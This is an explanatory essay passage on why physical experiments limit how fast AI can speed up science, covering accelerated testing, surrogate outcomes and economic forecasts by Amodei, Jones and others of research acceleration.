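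In the example, suppose batches of 25 raise the number of usable results needed from 120 to 160. The laboratory must run 200 experiments instead of 150, but it finishes in eight rounds, or 80 hours. Parallel work therefore uses more materials to save time, which is worthwhile when experiments are cheap. *Efficient discovery of responses of proteins to compounds using active learning* points out that large batches also suit work with a high set-up cost per batch.

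In Sin and colleagues' simulations of chemistry experiments, batches of 24 generally came close to the best conditions within five rounds, so batches of 96 could add little on most of the test problems. In the laboratory, they searched 88,000 possible conditions for a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction. Their algorithm, which chose the conditions for one 96-reaction plate at a time, found some with a yield of 76%, while two plates designed by chemists produced none that worked. For one drug ingredient, the method led to better production conditions in four weeks, after an earlier campaign had taken six months. The second campaign may have benefited from what the company learned in the first, so the algorithm and the plates may not account for all of the improvement.

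### What robots cannot hurry

Once the batches are large enough, the length of a round sets the pace. Kevin Meyer, an engineer who once developed catheters that measure oxygen in the blood, gives a small example. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, recalls spending a day designing each experiment, an hour running it in a fluid bath, and another day analysing it. AI could now shrink the two days to a coffee break, he thinks, but "the bath would still take an hour". For him that would be an enormous gain, because the physical step was so short. Many physical steps are much longer:

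| Process | Typical duration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing a ceramic powder | Hours to days; four hours at full heat in the A-Lab | Atoms must move between solid grains |
| Cell division | About 20 minutes for fast-growing *E. coli*, about a day for many human cell lines | The cell must copy its contents |
| 1,000 battery cycles | 83 days, at an hour to charge and an hour to discharge | The number of cycles and the safe current |
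| A mouse's life | Two to three years | Ageing |
| A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease | About 18 months of treatment | Patients decline slowly |

A robot that monitors many of these processes at once still can't make any of them finish sooner. For example, a biologist who edits a single human cell and needs a million identical copies must wait for 20 doublings, which takes about 20 days.

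Experiments take time for different reasons. An Alzheimer's trial lasts 18 months partly because memory tests are noisy. With more patients or a more precise test, doctors could detect a small difference earlier, but only after the treatment had begun to have an effect.

### Faster tests

Engineers have long shortened tests by making conditions harsher. Many materials degrade through chemical reactions, which run faster when hot. If one reaction with an energy barrier *E* causes the damage, raising the absolute temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂ speeds it up by a factor of

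exp[(*E* / *k*) (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 25 °C to 85 °C gives a factor of 96, so 38 days in an oven stand in for ten years on a shelf. But the answer is very sensitive to the barrier. If it were really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor would be 26, and the same 38 days would represent only 2.7 years. Heat can also cause damage that would never occur at room temperature, or miss damage that comes from vibration or sunlight. Accelerated ageing is therefore most reliable for materials whose way of failing engineers already know, and least reliable for new ones.

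A test can also stop early if its early results predict the final one. In 2019, a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute charged and discharged 124 lithium-ion cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. After 100 cycles, most cells had lost hardly any capacity, but the curve relating a cell's voltage to the charge it had delivered had already begun to change shape. A simple model based on this change predicted the lifetimes of cells that weren't used to build it, with an average error of about 9%.

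A year later, the group used the prediction to choose among 224 ways of charging a battery in ten minutes. It tested each cell for 100 cycles, or about four days, and a Bayesian algorithm picked the next set to test. The search took 16 days, whereas testing every option to the end would have taken more than 500. That baseline is weak because few engineers would test every option, but the project did combine two replies to the bottleneck objection on real hardware. Early prediction shortened each round, and the algorithm reduced the number of tests. However, the prediction relied on data from cells already run to failure, and it applied to one commercial type of cell. A battery with a new chemistry may wear out differently, and engineers would then need new full-length tests before they could trust the prediction.

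Another approach is to study something smaller or shorter-lived. Atoms take about a hundred times longer to spread through a grain ten times wider, so a fine powder or thin film can react much faster than a coarse one. Biologists who study ageing often start with the worm *C. elegans*, which lives for about three weeks, so they can complete dozens of worm lifespans in the time of one mouse study. The results may not carry over to larger or longer-lived subjects. Resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, lengthened the lives of yeast and worms in some laboratories, but a US National Institute on Aging testing programme found no effect on the lifespan of mice.

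### Biomarkers in place of late outcomes

In medicine, the usual shortcut is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that doctors can take early in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogate outcomes have clearly worked for HIV. An untreated infection typically takes about ten years to become AIDS, so trials that waited for illness or death could be very slow. Since the late 1990s, the US regulator has approved HIV drugs mainly on whether they keep the amount of virus in the blood very low for 48 weeks. The measure works because the virus causes the disease, and earlier trials had shown that patients whose virus levels fell were less likely to become ill or die.

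The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats after heart attacks. Patients who had many of them were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the drugs on patients whose irregular heartbeats they did suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

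A surrogate can therefore predict the outcome well in untreated patients and still mislead about a treatment. It is trustworthy only if the treatment affects the outcome mainly through what doctors measure. Researchers usually establish this by running trials of several similar drugs to the end, so the surrogate is least certain for a drug that works in an entirely new way.

Even an uncertain surrogate can save time. Imagine a campaign to slow ageing in mice that has a serial depth of four. If every round lasts a mouse's lifetime of two and a half years, the campaign takes ten years, however many mice the laboratory keeps. If the first three rounds can each end with a blood test after six months, and only the last waits for the mice to die, the campaign takes four years. Suppose the blood test has a probability *q* of being a good guide, and that when it is not, the researchers find out only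 at the end and start again with a different test that is equally likely to work. The campaign then takes 4/*q* years on average, so using blood tests saves time if *q* is above 40%. For a medicine, the calculation also has to include the patients who would take an ineffective or harmful drug before doctors found out.

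## How forecasts put the experimental bottleneck into numbers

Anyone who forecasts how fast AI will move science has to reduce these waits, failures and dependent rounds to one or two numbers. Some forecasters directly estimate how much faster a field will go. Others build the bottleneck into a formula, as one of the following:

- a share of research tasks that AI cannot take over;
- an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments;
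- a separate stock of laboratory capital, such as robots and instruments, that grows at its own pace;
- a fixed delay that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on how they model the experimental bottleneck. A fixed delay of three years rules out a revolution next year but hardly affects the next half-century, whereas a task that AI can never do may limit the pace of progress permanently.

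### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei estimates that "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He gets this figure by multiplying 5 to 10 years by ten, his guess at how much more often biologists would make major discoveries if they had many more talented and creative colleagues.

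No number in this estimate stands for experiments. They matter only through the assumptions that let Amodei apply the factor of ten to the whole of biology. One is that everything else in the field mostly follows from the major discoveries. By his own figures, these account for somewhat more than half of progress. If they account for exactly half, and the other half continues at its old pace, the total rate is

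0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the present one,

and 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. This sum also assumes that the two halves simply add up. If the discoveries are useless without the slower work, the gain is smaller still.

He also assumes that the unavoidable delay is short. Suppose that laboratories run so many projects at once that results arrive at *r* times the present rate, but only after a delay of *d* years. After *T* years, they have delivered

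*r* × (*T* − *d*)

years' worth of progress. With a rate of 10 and a delay of one year, 5 to 10 years bring 40 to 90 years of progress, which is close to Amodei's range. With a delay of four years, they bring only 10 to 60. The formula also explains why he can take a thousand years of progress in a decade more seriously than a hundred years in one. If the delay is a year, even a rate of 200 delivers nothing in the first year, but 1,800 years' worth by the end of the tenth.

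Amodei puts the delay for a drug at about a year from start to finish, and expects researchers to need a few tries. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes huge studies, and that AI would produce drugs with larger effects. But the vaccine trials also finished early because the virus was spreading fast, so enough people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. A trial for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's lacks this advantage. Amodei concedes in a footnote that biologists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

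He hopes that better cell models, animal models and simulations will reduce the number of attempts needed in patients. The virtual cells of 2026 are far from good enough for that. His estimate of the delay could nonetheless be about right for treatments with large, quick effects, and several years too short for the rest.

### Weak links and a worked example

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. The 2017 paper uses a standard economic model in which output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that improve slowly come to determine overall growth. The model has no parameter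 for laboratory experiments, which would be among the tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

The idea is easier to see with only two inputs. Let *A* be the amount of cognitive work, such as planning and analysis, and *E* the capacity to run experiments. Both start at 1, and

output = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*E*)

so output starts at 1 as well. If *A* rises tenfold, output rises to 1.8. If *A* grows without limit, the first term disappears and output reaches 2. Unlimited thinking therefore only doubles the pace of research. If experimental capacity also rises tenfold, the ceiling becomes 20.

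With *E* fixed, the formula is Amdahl's law with half of the time spent on physical work. It is symmetrical, so unlimited laboratories would only double the output of today's scientists. The formula therefore implies that neither more thinking nor more robots would be enough alone.

The example assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half. The general formula is

output = (0.5 *A*^θ + 0.5 *E*^θ)^(1/θ), with σ = 1 / (1 − θ)

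At a σ of zero, the scarcer input alone determines output. Below 1, the inputs are complements and there is a ceiling. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. The table gives output when experimental capacity stays at 1:

| Elasticity | Tenfold cognitive work | Thousandfold | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
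| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

A tenfold increase in thinking gives fairly similar results in every row, but an unlimited increase gives anything from a 40% gain to an infinite one. Several elasticities can therefore fit past data about equally well, even though they imply very different futures. A forecaster who picks 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises the ceiling eightfold, though historical evidence might not be able to distinguish the two values.

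Another difficulty with the formula is that a tenfold rise in capacity (*E*) is plausible for a field with many independent projects, but much less so for a single project with many steps that must be done in sequence, such as finding a cure for one disease.

### Benjamin Jones on research and development

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a later paper by one of the three economists, Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to research and answers Amodei directly. Jones treats a research project as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks to make the fastest progress. How much AI helps then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

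Jones mostly sets θ at −1, which is an elasticity of one half. The value comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. That study looked at variation in the people doing the research, not in their equipment, so it doesn't directly measure how well thinking can replace experiments. Jones takes the machines' share of research spending as one third, because labour's share is around two thirds in US and OECD statistics.

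Suppose every machine in use today became infinitely productive. The rate of progress would rise by a factor of

(1 − 1/3)⁻² = 2.25

The exponent is −2 because the laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 twice. The machine tasks no longer slow it down, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. They also no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks.

AI can gain more by taking over work that people do now. The middle column below gives values for Jones's preferred elasticity, and the other two apply his formulas to stronger and weaker bottlenecks:

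| What becomes infinitely productive | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| The same, and 25% of human tasks | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| The same, and 50% of human tasks | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| The same, and 90% of human tasks | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

At Jones's preferred elasticity, AI must take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however intelligent it is. He concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not speed up progress tenfold in a field where more than half of the human tasks require physical work. If the elasticity is two thirds, taking over about 30% of the tasks is enough.

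The last three rows are generous about experiments. They assume that furnaces, microscopes and animal houses become infinitely productive along with the AI, and Jones notes that large multiples are harder to reach if they do not. His formula can also cover the opposite case, in which AI does everything people do now at no cost, but the physical third of spending is as productive as before. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

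(1/3)⁻² = 9

This is close to Amodei's tenfold figure, but it depends on the laboratory putting its whole budget into equipment and materials, which triples its spending on them, and getting three times as much from them. That is realistic for plates and pipetting robots but much less so for an 18-month trial, because tripling the money does not make patients decline faster. Jones's model includes neither fixed delays nor steps that must happen in sequence, so even these ceilings are probably too high for research that waits on slow biology.

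Jones doesn't give experiments their own parameter. He expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but to speed up drug development or particle physics, where experiments matter more, perhaps only modestly.

Another economist, Alex Oettl, gives testing a term of its own. The slides for Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, split the productivity of research into four factors and multiply them:

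productivity = question generation × idea generation × design generation × testing

This formula multiplies its terms, so slow testing does not cap the overall gain, even though, according to the slides, a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. If AI makes idea generation a hundred times more productive and testing stays the same, the formula gives a hundredfold gain, whereas the worked example would give less than a twofold gain. Including a testing parameter does not ensure that a model accounts for the bottleneck, because the result also depends on how the model combines testing with the other stages.

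### Models without laboratories

The best-known models of the transition to advanced AI are mainly about computing power. *GATE* (2025), an interactive model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, links investment in chips and software to the tasks that AI can automate, then to economic output, and back to investment. It represents only research on computer hardware and software. It leaves out productivity growth from all other research, so it has no parameter for experiments in chemistry or biology.

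Some of the model's settings could represent a shortage of laboratories. Users can change how strongly tasks depend on one another and how costly it is to expand capital quickly. They can also add an input whose supply is fixed, such as land or natural resources, which may hold back growth once AI has automated most labour. But tasks in the model differ only in how much computing power it takes to automate them, with no distinction between manual and cognitive work. Users could therefore tighten these settings to study how scarcity in general slows an economy, but not to estimate how long it takes to develop a drug.

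Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which Cunningham and colleagues call an early formal model of AI takeoff, covers research on chips and software but also has no parameter for laboratory experiments. That omission is fine in a model of how quickly AI itself improves, but it becomes a flaw when people cite such a model as evidence that medicine or materials science will advance at the same speed.

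MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do make a forecast about technology in general. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main calculation compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability grows by a factor of about

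2.5 (more computing power) × 10 (more efficient models) = 25 a year

If this continues until AI does as much research as people do, total cognitive effort will start to grow far faster than it ever has. According to the paper's own summary, the conclusion holds even if developers soon stop adding computing power, efficiency improves more slowly, and AI does not speed up its own development.

These precautions all concern the supply of thinking. The 25-fold growth rate does not account for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the qualification that progress will be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Like Jones, they give particle physics and drug development as examples.

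In the worked example, if cognitive work grows 25-fold in one year and 25-fold again in the next, output rises to 1.92 times its starting level and then to 1.997 times, so the second year adds only about 4%. For research to run ten times as fast, experimental capacity would have to be at least five times what it is now, however much cognitive work was done. With an elasticity of 1, output would instead reach 5 times its starting level after one year and 25 times after two, with no new laboratories. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on an elasticity that the 25-fold calculation doesn't include.

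### The sceptics and the replies

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang make the sceptical case in a 2023 essay, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They argue that the tasks hardest to automate are weak links that will hold back the rest. In the worked example, this view corresponds to an elasticity of one half or less and slow growth in experimental capacity.

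The strongest evidence for a low elasticity is that science has already had nearly unlimited improvements in some tasks without a matching increase in overall progress. Jones points out that his computer finishes in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Computers also transformed data analysis in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work there. AlphaFold radically improved the prediction of protein structures, but drug development as a whole is not much faster.

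Jones adds that the same problem recurs in the wider economy. Even if AI speeds up research tenfold in some industries, the ones that improve slowly will hold back total growth, just as someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease.

A defender can reply that the computer and AlphaFold each improved a narrow set of tasks, whereas powerful AI would take over most tasks. Jones's own formulas support this reply, since the gains become very large once AI does 90% of the human work. The dispute is then about how much of that work is physical, and how soon robots can do the physical part.

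Amodei replies that such constraints can loosen over time, which in the formula lowers the weight of experiments. If the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the elasticity stays at one half, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. A forecast that holds the weight constant for decades may therefore be too pessimistic, but nobody has measured how quickly the weight falls.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds that none decisively rules it out. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because some inputs, namely land, energy and capital, are hard to accumulate quickly. Laboratory equipment is a kind of capital, but the time an experiment takes is not, and more investment may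 not shorten it.

Even if bottlenecks limit AI to a modest speed-up, it could still change the world. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely good at half of today's machine tasks and did nothing else, progress would speed up by 44%. That would raise productivity growth of 1.8% a year to 2.6%, making people about 50 times richer after 150 years. Most economists would call this a huge success, though it is far less than Amodei or MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

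### When the experiments are computations

In AI research, an experiment is usually a training run, so experimental capacity consists of computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this "experimental compute" as an input alongside researchers and AI systems, and cite an estimate that it took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, against 10% for the final training of models. It is unknown whether more thinking can replace it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily cognitive work and computing can replace each other. In one version of their model, the two are substitutes. In another, which accounts for how large experiments at the frontier have become, they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and ask how much each new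 model raises research productivity. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in computing or staff if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from models that had improved by about 16 points, which is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4) and probably an overestimate. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a rapid acceleration. Even a rapid acceleration would not carry over directly to chemistry or medicine, because the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and no one has shown that laboratory capacity can grow that fast.

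### Whether any forecast uses laboratory data

None of these forecasts bases its numbers on measurements from automated laboratories. Amodei's numbers come from the history of biology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's come from trends in computing. Jones comes closest, using a bottleneck parameter estimated from research teams and a spending share from national statistics, but neither measures how long a round of experiments takes, how many experiments fail or how many must run in sequence.

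One reason is that the published laboratory figures do not fit the models. Experimental capacity, *E*, should count useful results per year, but each way of measuring it gives a different answer, so a forecaster could defend almost any number by choosing the right study. Treating the median acceleration factor of 6 as a sixfold rise in *E* would raise the ceiling in the worked example from 2 to 12. Using the factor of 1.3 from the comparison between an algorithm and people would raise it to only 2.6. The Ginkgo campaign tested about 20 times as many mixtures per month as the earlier one at Northwestern, which would raise the ceiling to 40, although the campaign's result was a 40% cut in cost.

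The elasticity is even harder to measure. Jones suggests that researchers list the tasks in a particular field, compare AI with people on each, and then vary the inputs to see how the result changes. He points to the PaperBench benchmark as a model. It splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that examiners can grade separately, and the best AI system managed 21% of the work. All of that work is done on a computer, whereas a version for wet laboratories would have to include growing the cells.

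Cunningham and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, which could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing. Because that is expensive, they also suggest surveying managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

The same survey would be easy to run in chemistry or biology, but it might not pin down the elasticity. If cognitive work doubles and experimental capacity stays fixed, output in the worked example rises to 1.26 times its original level at an elasticity of one third and 1.41 times at an elasticity of 1. Few managers could tell the difference. If cognitive work rose a hundredfold, the difference would be clear, because output would rise to 1.4 times its original level at the lower elasticity and 10 times at the higher. A laboratory could not hire a hundred times as many scientists for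 a test, but it could give some of its projects a hundred times as much work by AI agents, keep machine time the same, and compare the results.
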